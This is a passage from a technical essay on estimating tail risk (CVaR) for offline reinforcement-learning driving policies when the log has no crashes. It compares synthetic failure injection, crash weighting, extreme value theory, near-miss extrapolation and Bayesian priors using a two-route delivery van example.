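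The experimenter built the hazard and knows its probability, so they can calculate the policy's true CVaR by counting how often it exposes itself to the hazard. Estimating the CVaR from the outcomes of trips instead would take about 200,000 trips for a standard error of 5 points on the fast route. The test should also record the CVaR that the critic predicted, because a policy may choose the slow route for a reason unrelated to crashes. The experimenter could detect this if the critic still predicted 10 for the fast route.

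A policy that always takes the slow route would get a perfect score in the original environment without learning anything. To rule this out, the experimenter needs a second environment in which the fast route is safe. Its log would look almost the same as the first log after the deletions, with returns of 10 on the fast route and 8 on the slow one. But the fast route is the right choice there, and taking the slow one loses 2 points, compared with the 48.5 lost by taking the fast route in the original environment.

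No method can reliably choose correctly in both environments from these logs alone, because the logs don't distinguish them. A method that does so must have information about the crash from another source. The experimenter should name that source, because training on failures from the test simulator would put the answer in the training data.

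## Can synthetic failures fill the gap?

Failure injection adds simulated, edited or generated failures to the training data, giving the learner information about crashes that the log doesn't contain. Engineers can shift a logged trajectory until it hits something, steer another vehicle into the learner's path, run a policy in a simulator until it crashes, or use a learned model to generate video of a crash. These methods can teach a learner what leads to a crash, but estimating CVaR also requires the probability of the crash, which few of them address.

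### Shifting a safe trajectory

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) is an early example from driving. Its training data came from about 60 days of continuous expert driving, cut into 26 million examples, and contained no real collisions. A network that only imitated these examples could get stuck behind a parked car or hit it.

They therefore made altered copies of some trajectories. They kept the start and end of the logged path, moved the midpoint by up to 0.5 m along each axis, turned the vehicle's heading there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve through the three points. They discarded curves too sharp to drive but kept those that ran off the road or into other vehicles. Altering the scenes was easy because the network's input was a top-down drawing with each vehicle as a box, whereas altering camera images would have been much harder.

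An imitator should not copy a path that ends in a collision, so Bansal and colleagues gave the altered examples a tenth of the normal weight and added losses that penalise bad outcomes directly. The collision loss is

collision loss = average over all pixels of B · Obj

where B is the predicted probability that the vehicle covers a pixel, and Obj is 1 if another road user is there and 0 otherwise. A similar loss penalises overlap with anything that is not road, and a third penalises straying from the shape of the intended path. Without the altered examples, the collision loss would soon have stopped having an effect, because a network that drives like the experts hardly ever overlaps anything.

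They then added these ingredients one at a time and tested each network in 20 simulated variations of each situation.

| Training | Hits a parked car | Recovers from a bad position |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | About half the time | 0% |
| Altered trajectories added | About half the time | 50% |
| New losses added as well | About half the time | 50% |
| Same, with half the weight on imitation | About half the time | 100% |
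| Same, with imitation switched off for a random half of examples | 10% | 100% |

Altered trajectories helped the network recover, but it kept hitting the parked car until training switched imitation off for half the examples. Halving the weight on imitation was not enough. The last network was not the best in every situation. Behind a slow car, it twice tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road.

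The experiment also gives a real example of the worse model scoring better on held-out data. The network trained only by imitation drove far worse than the last network, but it predicted the expert's path more accurately on 10,000 held-out examples of expert driving.

ChauffeurNet could be trained without knowing the probability of a collision, because its loss penalises any predicted overlap, however unlikely the situation. A risk-averse critic's estimates depend on that probability, which the altered trajectories do not provide. The random shifts show that a vehicle half a metre to the left would hit a parked car, but not how often the vehicle would be in that position.

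### Adversaries based on real crashes

Altering the learner's own path misses crashes that other drivers cause. Adversarial scenario generation changes another vehicle's path instead. Stoler and colleagues built their danger labels and their collection of 144 crash scenarios for such a generator.

The generator takes a logged scene and picks one vehicle as the adversary. A prediction model produces 32 possible paths for that vehicle, and the generator keeps the six that come closest to the learning driver's paths on earlier attempts. It then selects the one most similar to known unsafe behaviour. The similarity measure is learned from ordinary driving and refined on the real crashes. The driver then practises in the altered scene, and the cycle repeats.

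Two earlier generators, CAT and SEAL, chose paths mainly by how close they came to a collision or how harshly they forced the driver to react. This can produce crashes that would rarely happen. In one scene, SEAL's adversary drove across a lane towards the edge of the road, and a car repeating its logged path hit it side-on. In the crash-based version of the scene, both vehicles turned into the same lane and touched lightly. Stoler and colleagues replaced the selection rule in both generators and compared the drivers trained with each version.

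| Training scenes | Success | Crashes | Leaves the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered logs | 36.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT, based on real crashes | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| SEAL | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL, based on real crashes | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

These are averages over seven test settings and four training runs. Practising against adversaries reduced the crash rate by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points, which is good evidence that drivers can learn from synthetic danger. Basing the adversaries on real crashes barely changed the crash rate. The higher success rates, an average gain of 9.2% according to the paper, came from drivers leaving the road less often.

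Training on scenes from the crash-based versions of CAT and SEAL gave better results than training on scenes from the originals, even though the crash-based scenes were milder. Drivers succeeded in 39% of them on average, compared with about a third of the original scenes. However, these drivers learned by trial and error in a simulator, so the experiment does not test whether the scenes would improve an offline learner's estimate of its lower tail.

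### Collisions for the critic, successes for the policy

*Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the use of collision data in offline learning. A robot with a laser scanner had to cross cluttered rooms without a map. The log contained 200,000 simulated transitions, one in ten of them from an episode that ended in a collision.

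The critic learned from both kinds of episode, but the policy learned only from the successful ones, because a collision shows what to avoid but not what to do instead. The policy imitated each logged action with a weight of exp(β·A), where A is the critic's estimate of how much the action's value exceeds the state's usual value, and β sets how strongly A affects the weight.

| Training | Success | Collisions |
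|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation of successes | 82.2% | 13.1% |
| Offline learning from successes only | 83.3% | 12.3% |
| Offline learning from all episodes mixed together | 80.8% | 14.8% |
| Collisions for the critic only | 85.3% | 10.9% |

Simply mixing in the collisions gave the worst result. Treating them separately did best, but it beat learning from successes alone by only 1.4 percentage points, and the results for successes alone had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The evidence for keeping collisions away from the policy is therefore stronger than the evidence that collisions helped.

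The same precaution makes sense for O-RAAC and RAMAC, which each have a component that imitates the log. If an engineer added synthetic crashes to the log without keeping them separate, that component would learn to reproduce the manoeuvres that caused the crashes.

Another common worry is that a learner shown many failures will become too cautious, and there is some evidence for this. In the experiments by Stoler and colleagues, drivers trained with another generator, GOOSE, succeeded less often than drivers trained without adversaries (31.2% against 36.1%). A driver trained with SEAL swerved away from a merging car and hit a different one. Wang and colleagues guarded against excessive caution by limiting collisions to 1.5% of the critic's training samples, or about four in each batch of 256, although collisions made up 10% of the data.

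That limit may suit a robot that has to keep moving, but it is not an estimate of how often robots collide. If crashes made up 1.5% of a critic's samples for the fast route, they would fill the worst 1%, and the estimated CVaR would be −1,000.

### World models that predict safe endings

A driving world model is a learned simulator that takes a camera image and a planned path and generates a video of what happens next. In principle, it could turn any logged scene into a crash. Waymo (2026) has presented one that generates camera and lidar data for rare events, such as a reckless driver leaving the road. Waymo uses its simulations to train its technology on unusual situations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026).

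One objection is that a world model trained on crash-free logs will generate crash-free videos. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested this with dashcam footage of 100 real accidents. Researchers gave each model an image from half a second before the impact and the path the car actually took. Vista and GEM, two existing models, generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of the scenes. Most often, the car in the video slowed or stopped even though its given path continued, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. Sometimes the other vehicle disappeared from the video.

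Using these videos as a source of failures would be worse than having no failures, because a critic trained on them would learn that a car half a second from a collision usually escapes.

The same researchers trained a new model on videos of ordinary driving and real accidents, with extra weight on the parts of the image that contain other road users. It generated a collision in 86% of the accident scenes. It also generated false collisions in 8% of 50 safe dashcam clips, compared with 2% for each of the older models. On 100 clips from nuScenes, no model had a false collision rate above 1%.

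Better predictions also led to better decisions. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tested this by moving a pedestrian dummy into the path of a real van and using each model's videos to choose between driving on and braking. Once the dummy was in the van's path, the new model led to braking in all 30 decisions, compared with nine for Vista. Before the crossing, the new model led to unnecessary braking in three of 30 decisions, and Vista in none. All three errors came just before the dummy began to move, so they are minor compared with the improvement in braking when it was needed.

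The accident videos worked because they came from outside the ordinary driving log. A conventional simulator can also supply crashes. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) added 88,000 clips from the driving simulator CARLA to about 4 million real ones. Some of the simulated clips came from a program that chose its steering and speed at random, and so did things no competent driver would do. Without the simulated clips, the model's error in following a given path on unfamiliar real roads rose from 0.86 to 1.18. But those paths came from expert drivers, so this error does not measure how well the model predicts crashes.

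Waymo's model has a third source because it builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which was trained on a large and varied set of videos. This training lets the model draw on events that Waymo's cars have not recorded, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*.

Basic physics may be enough to predict a collision a few seconds away. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) tested a language-guided driving program among recorded human drivers. Without any prediction, the program collided in nearly half the episodes. A world model that checked its actions cut this to 2.8%, and a simple rule that assumed every vehicle would keep its current velocity cut it to 1.8%. The difference was only five episodes, which could be chance. The world model raised fewer false alarms, flagging 10% of safe actions, compared with 17% for the rule. But for the van at the depot,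 neither method can estimate how often there will be a queue beyond the blind bend.

### Simulated drivers and real ones

A simulator can differ from the world in how it looks and in how the agents in it behave. The first difference has reasonable solutions. ChauffeurNet avoided it by using boxes instead of camera images, and Wang and colleagues trained a robot policy entirely in simulation, then ran it successfully on two real robots.

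The behaviour of simulated drivers is a greater problem for a tail estimate, because it determines how often crashes happen. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) compared eight models of human highway drivers on the same simulated three-lane road. The models trained on data crashed and left the road substantially more often than the rule-based ones. If an engineer simulated a million trips on the fast route and counted the crashes, the count would depend heavily on the choice of driver model, and more realistic images would not correct this.

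### Where, how severe and how often

Suppose an engineer adds a good set of 50 synthetic crashes to the fast route's 500 logged trips. Crashes then make up 50 of 550 trips, or 9%. The worst 1% of trips are all crashes, so the estimated CVaR at level 0.01 is −1,000 instead of −40.5. Even the estimated mean falls to −82.

To correct this, the engineer can give each synthetic crash a smaller weight. With n logged trips, m synthetic crashes and an assumed crash rate p, the weight is

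w = n·p / (m·(1 − p))

For 500 trips, 50 crashes and a crash rate of one in 2,000, the weight w is about 0.005, so the 50 crashes together count as a quarter of one trip. The estimated CVaR is then −40.5.

| Weight on each of 50 crashes | Crash rate it represents | Estimated CVaR of the fast route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 11 | −1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 101 | −990 |
| 0.005 | 1 in 2,000 | −40.5 |
| 0.0002 | 1 in 50,000 | 7.98 |
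| 0.00005 | 1 in 200,000 | 9.5 |

The slow route's CVaR is 8, so every weight down to 0.0002 makes the learner choose the slow route. These weights give the right answer only because the fast route really is dangerous. If it crashed once in 200,000 trips, it would be the better route, and a learner that left the synthetic crashes unweighted would wrongly avoid it. Choosing the weight amounts to choosing the crash rate, and the synthetic crashes provide no evidence for either.

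Published methods set the share of failures for purposes other than estimating tail risk. ChauffeurNet uses a weight of 0.1 to keep the network from learning to drive erratically, and on the fast route that weight would give a CVaR of −990. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, about 40% of the training clips showed a crash before the researchers repeated clips of turns to balance the data. A vehicle that repeats its logged drive in the scenes CAT generates fails in 82% of them. These shares are sensible for teaching a model what danger looks like, but a critic that took them as probabilities would get the tail estimate badly wrong.

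The engineer must also add the crashes to the right route. If both routes receive 50 unweighted crashes, both have an estimated CVaR of −1,000, which gives the learner no basis for choosing between them. Correct weights do not solve this. With a weight of 0.005 on both routes, the estimated CVaR is −40.5 for the fast route and −42.4 for the slow one, so the learner again chooses the fast route because its ordinary trips are better.

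A world model's false collisions can have the same effect. If it generates a collision in 1% of safe trips on each route, the false crashes alone fill the worst 1% and both estimates are −1,000. Tests on 50 or 100 clips can't show whether a model is accurate enough, since the crash rate that matters here is one in 2,000 or less.

Crash severity needs less precise modeling. If fewer than 1% of trips end in a crash, CVaR at the 1% level depends on the crashes' average return, not on how much their returns vary. CVaR is −40.5 whether every crash returns −1,000 or half return −100 and half −1,900. Frequency and severity can also offset each other. One crash in 1,000 trips, with a return of −495, gives −40.5 too. But a simulator's own penalties may be on the wrong scale. Yang and colleagues trained their reward model on CARLA's infraction score, which combines collisions with lesser faults such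 as driving too slowly. If a reward model scored the fast route's crashes at only −30, the route's CVaR would rise to about 8 and the learner would have no reason to avoid it.

A critic can fail to learn from a crash even when the crash is correctly weighted. At a rate of one in 2,000, a critic with 200 fixed quantiles would still miss it, and it would appear in only about one in eight batches of 256 samples. The engineer can sample crashes more often and scale down their loss to compensate. If crashes make up 1.5% of the samples, for example, multiplying the loss on each by 0.033 restores the effective rate of one in 2,000.

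Generating crashes at their natural rate would be slow in any case. The accident-trained world model takes about 23 seconds on one GPU to generate a 25-frame clip. If one clip in 2,000 contained a crash, it would take about 13 hours to generate each crash.

Sometimes the log can supply the frequency of crashes. Suppose an engineer knows that the learned policy brakes half a second later than the operators. At 30 mph, the van travels another 6.7 m in that time. The engineer can replay every logged trip with the delay and count how many vans hit the queue beyond the blind bend. If five of the 500 vans had stopped with less than 6.7 m to spare, those trips become crashes, and the estimated rate is one in 100. Each crash replaces the trip it came from, so it needs no separate weight.

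The replay also shows where each crash would happen and how severe it would be. A van that had 5 m to spare and braked at 7 m/s² would now hit the queue at about 11 mph, and the penalty for that might be much less than 1,000 points. Unlike ChauffeurNet's random shifts, this change represents a known difference between the operators and the policy, so the crash count is meaningful. The replay can reveal only crashes that were half a second away from something in the log. If no logged driver met a fallen tree, there is no trip to replay, and the engineer has to assume a rate from prior knowledge.

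## Can catastrophes be extrapolated from milder events?

An engineer who adds synthetic crashes to a log still has to decide how often crashes happen. Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating how often large losses occur, using only data on smaller ones. It describes how quickly losses become rarer as they grow, so a statistician can fit the pattern to moderate losses and extend it to larger ones. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) lists meteorology, hydrology and finance among the fields that use it.

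### Fitting a tail and extending it

In the earlier log, every completed fast trip returned exactly 10. Suppose that traffic now delays some trips. A trip's loss is how many points its return falls below the route's usual return, so on the fast route a trip that returns 7 has a loss of 3, and a crash has a loss of 1,010.

The standard procedure, called peaks over threshold, starts with a threshold u, such as a loss of 3 points. The engineer keeps only the losses above u and records the excess y of each, which is the loss minus u. They then fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. Under this distribution, the probability that an excess is larger than y is

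(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), or e^(−y/σ) if ξ = 0

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how quickly large ones become rare. With a positive shape, the probability of an excess falls slowly as its size grows, and very large losses remain possible. With a negative shape, no excess can be larger than σ/|ξ|.

A theorem from the 1970s justifies the choice of distribution. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses converge to this form as the threshold approaches the largest possible loss.

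Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, give the CVaR that follows from the fit. Let s be the share of losses above u divided by the target level α, where α is smaller than that share. The mean loss over the worst fraction α is then

u + σ/(1 − ξ) · (1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ), or u + σ(1 + ln s) if ξ = 0

The shape must be below 1, because otherwise the mean is infinite.

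For example, suppose 5% of fast trips have a loss above u, the scale is 2 and the target is the worst 0.1% of trips, so s = 50. With a shape of 0.2, the worst 0.1% begins at a loss of u + 11.9. Losses beyond that level exceed it by 5.5 on average, so their mean is u + 17.3. The last column of the table shows the mean loss converted back into a return, with u = 3.

| Shape ξ | Mean loss over the worst 0.1% | Estimated CVaR of the fast route at level 0.001 |
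|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | u + 6.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 | u + 9.8 | −2.8 |
| 0.2 | u + 17.3 | −10.3 |
| 0.4 | u + 34.8 | −27.8 |

The answer depends heavily on the shape, which is hard to estimate from a small log. In 500 fast trips, about 25 losses would exceed the threshold. If the true shape is 0.2, a maximum likelihood estimate from 25 losses has a standard error of about 0.24 by the usual large-sample formula, so an estimate of 0 or 0.4 would not be surprising.

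All four estimates are far from the true CVaR. With one crash in 2,000 trips, crashes make up half of the worst 0.1% of trips, and the true CVaR is about −500. Even with a shape parameter of 0.4, the fitted distribution implies a loss as large as a crash only once in about 12 million trips.

With a higher threshold, the distribution may fit the losses above it better, but there are fewer of them, so the estimates become noisier.

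### Tails fitted to simulated episodes

Davar and colleagues built this estimate into a policy-learning method. In each iteration, the method simulates a batch of episodes, fits the tail of their total losses and calculates CVaR. It then changes each policy parameter slightly, simulates again, and adjusts the policy to lower the estimated loss. Because the threshold has to change with the policy, the method uses a statistical test to choose it from 20 candidates between the 79th and 98th percentiles.

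They first tested the new method on losses drawn from a generalised Pareto distribution, the most favourable case for it. Each batch held 2,000 losses, and the target was the worst 0.2%. A plain average of the worst losses could use only four per batch, whereas the new method could fit the tail to between 40 and 420. The new method approached the best policy faster, and its advantage grew as they raised the distribution's shape parameter from 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.8.

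Their second test involved a firm that has sold an option, which lets the buyer purchase a stock later at a fixed price. The firm must decide how much of one kind of exposure to offset. The target was the worst 0.1% of outcomes, so a batch of 1,000 simulated price histories held one outcome in that range, and a batch of 10,000 held ten. The fitted tail again produced smaller errors than the plain average, especially with the smaller batches, although neither method converged to the true optimum.

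The runs with small batches had one extreme outcome per batch and 500 iterations, so the learner saw about 500 such outcomes in total. An offline learner with a log of 1,000 episodes would have just one.

In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) extend the method to neural networks. Changing one parameter at a time is too slow for a network with thousands, so they calculate how the estimated CVaR responds to all the parameters at once.

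The hedging test includes something closer to a crash. The stock starts at 100, and the option pays out only if the price is above 140 after 63 trading days. Ordinary price movements would have to add up to more than three standard deviations to reach that price, so nearly all payouts come from rare sudden jumps. About 2.5% of price histories contain a jump. The networks trained on 50,000 to 400,000 simulated histories, which would include roughly 1,200 to 9,900 jumps and 50 to 400 histories in the worst 0.1%.

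A network trained with the fitted tail did about as well on 100,000 new price histories as one trained on the plain average of the worst losses. Both had a mean hedging error of −1.31, where higher values are worse. Pérez Mendoza and Godin then tested both networks on 3,000 histories from the most extreme 0.1% of market outcomes.

| Hedging error on extreme market outcomes | Plain average | Fitted tail |
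|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The improvement appeared at every training size, but the researchers caution that it does not imply an equal reduction in overall risk. In a separate comparison over four training runs, the fitted tail lowered CVaR faster at first, but the two approaches were about equal after 20 of the 50 passes through the training data. The fitted tail helped with extreme events of a kind already in that data. They did not train the network on histories without jumps, which would be the equivalent of a crash-free log.

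A new policy's losses are also easier to work out from logged data in hedging than in driving. In the simulation, the firm's trades do not move the stock price, so the learner can calculate what any policy would have lost on the same price history. A van's actions change what the traffic does next, so a log of other people's trips does not give the losses of a new policy.

### Tails fitted to the critic's own output

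The other two methods put the generalised Pareto distribution inside a distributional critic and fit it to the critic's estimates rather than to observed losses.

The extreme-value actor-critic of Somavaji NS and colleagues replaces the worst 4% of the critic's predicted returns with a fitted tail. One network predicts the tail's shape and scale for each state and action, and is trained to match samples drawn from the critic's extreme quantiles. The fitted tail then supplies 4% of the critic's training targets.

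They trained it by trial and error on simulated robots. Each step in a risky region had a 5% chance of a 30- or 50-point penalty. They do not report how many penalties each agent received, but an agent that spent a tenth of its 100,000 training steps in the region would have received about 500. The rival methods in the results below are two online versions of the method by Armengol Urpí and colleagues and one other risk-averse method.

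| Robot | Share of steps in the risky region | Best rival | CVaR at level 0.05 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 2.9% | 16.6% | 156.7 | 148.4 |
| Hopping | 3.7% | 11.1% | 105.7 | 90.7 |
| Walking | 3.0% | 14.8% | 170.1 | 147.8 |

The agents clearly spent less time in danger, but the gains in CVaR are small compared with the variation between training runs, and they depend on the type of penalty. When the running robot's penalties varied continuously instead of being all or nothing, the new method had the worst CVaR of the four, at 116, compared with 210 for the best. The results also depend on the threshold. Replacing the worst 10% of the distribution instead of the worst 4% raised the running robot's time in danger from 2.9% to 35.2%, although its CVaR improved.

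The critic's predictions were closer to the actual returns than the rival critics' predictions were. This is encouraging, but Somavaji NS and colleagues compared each critic's predictions with its own agent's returns, and an agent that avoids the penalties has less variable returns, which are easier to predict.

In *EX-DRL*, Malekzadeh, Poulos and colleagues (2024) used a similar design to hedge a portfolio of options. Their fitted tail covers the lowest 5% of the critic's quantiles, and its shape parameter must lie between 0 and 1. They trained and tested in a simulated market and do not report how many extreme losses occurred in training. Over 5,000 test scenarios in a volatile market, the agent trained on CVaR at level 0.01 had a 1% quantile of −13.00, against −14.58 for an agent without the fitted tail. Its mean was slightly worse, at −5.35 against −5.25. The agent without the fitted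 tail also did slightly better at two of the volatility levels they tested. Malekzadeh, Poulos and colleagues attribute this to using the same 5% threshold throughout.

Fitting a tail to a critic's output can smooth noisy quantiles, and Somavaji NS and colleagues show that it can reduce their variance, but it cannot add information about crashes. If the critic predicts 10 at every quantile level, every excess is zero and the fitted tail is also flat at 10. If training has left an arbitrary slope in the lowest quantiles, the fitted tail extends that slope.

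None of these four methods learned from a fixed log in its published experiments. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fits a tail to the costs of the current policy and acknowledges that extreme samples often require risky or expensive exploration, which is impossible with a fixed log.

### Why delays do not predict crashes

Extrapolation needs a tail that continues smoothly beyond the data. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* calls this an implicit assumption of extreme value theory. The fast route's losses violate it, because none fall between the few points lost to a delay and the 1,010 lost in a crash. If crash losses varied, the theorem could still hold for thresholds above every delay, but only crashes would exceed such a threshold, and the log contains no crashes.

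A statistical test of the fit would not reveal the problem, because delays on their own may follow a generalised Pareto distribution perfectly. Pérez Mendoza and Godin note that passing their test does not prove that the true tail has this form.

Sometimes the log contains no milder events to extrapolate from. In the original two-route log, every fast trip returns 10, so no loss exceeds any threshold. The methods of Davar and colleagues and of Pérez Mendoza and Godin both revert to the plain average of the worst outcomes when they find no suitable threshold, which here is 10.

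Safeguards against unstable estimates also limit how far the methods can extrapolate. Pérez Mendoza and Godin keep the shape between 0 and 0.5 and place the threshold no lower than the 80th percentile. Under their formula, the estimated loss at level 0.001 can therefore exceed the threshold by at most 27 times the average excess. If delays above the threshold exceed it by 2 points on average, the estimate can be at most about 55 points above the threshold, whereas a crash is a loss of 1,010 points.

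A fitted tail could still lead the learner to choose the slow route. If both routes have u = 3 and a scale of 2, but the fitted shape is 0.2 for the fast route and 0 for the slow one, their CVaRs at level 0.001 are −10.3 and −4.8. The learner then chooses correctly because of a difference in delays that may be only noise. Swapping the two shapes would make the fast route look better by a wide margin.

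### From near-misses to crash rates

Extrapolation is more likely to work with a physical quantity that changes continuously between an ordinary trip and a crash. One such quantity is time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. It is several seconds in relaxed driving, perhaps one second in a near-miss, and zero in a crash. According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers*, Songchitruksa and Tarko applied the idea to junctions in 2006, using instead the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it.

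Suppose an engineer counts any time to collision below d seconds as a near-miss. The excess is then the amount by which the time falls below d, and a crash is an excess of d. The fitted probability that a near-miss becomes a crash is

(1 + ξd/σ)^(−1/ξ), or e^(−d/σ) if ξ = 0

Suppose that d is 1.5 seconds, one fast trip in 20 includes a near-miss, and the fit gives a shape of 0 and a scale of 0.326 seconds. Under this fit, one near-miss in 100 becomes a crash, so there is one crash in 2,000 fast trips, which is the true rate. The engineer still has to supply the return for a crash. If it is −1,000, the estimated CVaR at level 0.01 is −40.5, which is correct. A log of 500 trips with 25 near-misses and no crash could produce this estimate.

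The result is again very sensitive to the shape. The scale stays at 0.326 in this table.

| Shape ξ | Near-misses per crash | Trips per crash | Estimated CVaR of the fast route at level 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26 | 520 | −183 |
| 0 | 100 | 2,000 | −40.5 |
| −0.1 | 480 | 9,600 | −0.5 |
| −0.2 | 330,000 | 6.5 million | 9.98 |

The learner correctly takes the slow route, which has a CVaR of 8, unless the estimated shape falls below about −0.15. With 25 near-misses, the standard error of the shape is about 0.2, so the wrong choice is quite possible. But the estimate is much better than the one from delays, which was wrong for every plausible shape.

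Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, compared this kind of prediction with police crash records from 2021 to 2023. They simulated an hour of traffic at each of five junctions in Leeds, five times with a rule-based model of drivers and five times with a model that had learned from more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. They then fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the near-misses to predict crash rates.

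Predictions from the learned model's near-misses were consistent with the records. The rule-based model gave no meaningful predictions, presumably because Liu and colleagues had not calibrated it to the junctions. Counting the learned model's simulated crashes also gave poor results. An engineer with a good traffic simulator may therefore do better to extrapolate from its near-misses than to count its crashes.

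The evidence is limited to five junctions, and three years of records give only a rough crash rate for each. A junction with six crashes in that time, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 4.4 crashes per year. Predictions that fall within such a wide interval may still be too imprecise to rank two similar routes.

Near-misses also predict only crashes that develop in the same way. Hard braking behind a queue can indicate how often vans will hit the queue, but not how often a tired driver will drift off the road without braking or a tyre will burst. Each kind of crash needs its own measure, such as distance from the edge of the road for drifting, and some may have no measurable warning.

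The estimate is also specific to the drivers who had the near-misses. If a learned policy's slower braking reduced every time to collision by half a second, the fit with a shape of 0 would put its crash rate at one in 430 trips instead of one in 2,000. Engineers can make this correction only if they know how the policy differs from the drivers.

### Logs without near-misses

Near-misses reduce the amount of data needed only if they are much more common than crashes. At the rates recorded in SHRP 2, a log long enough to contain 25 near-crashes would also contain about 14 crashes. A looser definition of a near-miss yields more events, but the added events are further from a crash, so the engineer has to extrapolate further.

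Skilled operators can make the extrapolation badly wrong. Suppose they always slow down early enough to keep the time to collision above 2 seconds. If their closest approaches cluster just above that limit, the fitted shape parameter will be negative and the largest excess the fit allows will fall short of a crash, so the estimated crash rate will be exactly zero. The fit correctly describes these operators, but a policy with slower reactions would not stay within their limit.

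An engineer might recover some of the hidden danger by imagining that the driver had not reacted, as Stoler and colleagues do. But if a hazard never appears in the log, there is no margin to extrapolate from. The log can then provide only an upper limit on the crash rate, such as 0.6% for 500 crash-free trips, and any more precise figure has to depend on an assumed probability.

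## Can a prior supply the probability of an outcome never seen?

An engineer can add a crash to the critic's predictions by choosing its return R and probability p, even though no logged trip ended in one. In Bayesian statistics, a prior expresses what someone believes about a quantity such as p before seeing the data, and updating it with the data gives a posterior. A crash-free log can only revise an estimate of p that the engineer already has.

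### Adding the crash

If F⁻¹ is the critic's quantile function, the new quantile function is

R, for levels u below p

F⁻¹((u − p)/(1 − p)), for higher levels

The crash takes up the lowest levels, and the critic's own quantiles fill the rest. The engineer can make this change when the policy consults the critic, without retraining it. If R is −1,000 and p is below α, the estimated CVaRs become

fast route: 10 − 1,010 · p/α

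slow route: 8 − 1,008 · p/α

Correctly weighted synthetic crashes would give the same numbers. Here p is the probability for a whole trip, so adding it at every step would be a mistake. If the chance of a crash were one in 1,500 at each of 600 decisions, about a third of all trips would end in a crash.

### The rule of three

One way to choose p is to take the highest crash rate that the log leaves plausible. With 95% confidence, that limit after n crash-free trips is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), as calculated earlier. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n

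p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

With 500 crash-free trips on each route, the rule gives a CVaR at level 0.01 of −596 for the fast route and −596.8 for the slow one, so the learner still takes the fast route, as it did with the exact limit. More data of the same kind would not change the choice, because when both routes have the same p, the fast route's CVaR is higher by 2 − 2p/α, which is positive for any p below 1%.

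If the operators had logged 5,000 slow trips instead of 500, the slow route would score −52.5 and the learner would choose it. That is the right choice, but the learner would make it only because the slow route has the longer record, and 5,000 fast trips would have helped the fast route just as much. Even one extra slow trip is enough to make the learner switch, because the slow route scores −595.6 with 501 slow trips against 500 fast ones.

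An upper limit is also a poor estimate of how often something happens. Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that did not appear in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can overstate how often they occur.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how a cautious limit can backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper limit as the false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while a prior based on medical advice gave 5.3%. The higher false-positive rate looked cautious but made the illness seem less likely. Similarly, a high limit on the crash rate of the van's slow route hides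 the advantage of the safer choice.

### From a prior to an estimate

The usual prior for a probability is the beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to

p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1)

and a mean of a/(a + b). Multiplying it by (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of n crash-free trips, adds n to the second exponent. The posterior is therefore Beta(a, b + n), with mean

a / (a + b + n)

The prior acts like an earlier record of *a* crashes in *a* + *b* trips. The posterior mean is the probability that the next trip ends in a crash, so it is the value of *p* to use in the CVaR formulas.

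Statisticians who want to keep their own opinions out of an analysis often use a "noninformative" prior, which is symmetric between p and 1 − p. Winkler and colleagues point out that the common ones give very different results when the event has never occurred, and that they all put half their probability on rates above 50%. Nobody thinks a road's crash rate is that likely to exceed 50%. The table applies several priors to 500 crash-free trips on each route.

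| Prior for the fast route | Prior for the slow route | Fast route's CVaR at level 0.01 | Slow route's CVaR at level 0.01 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(a, a), a close to 0 | Same | 10 | 8 | Fast |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Same | −90.8 | −92.6 | Fast |
| Beta(1, 1) | Same | −191.2 | −192.8 | Fast |
| Beta(1, 999) | Beta(1, 99999) | −57.3 | 7.0 | Slow |
| Beta(1, 99999) | Beta(1, 999) | 9.0 | −59.2 | Fast |

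The last two rows use the same log and the same two priors, but swap which route gets which prior. The difference between the priors determines the decision, and the log has almost no effect on it.

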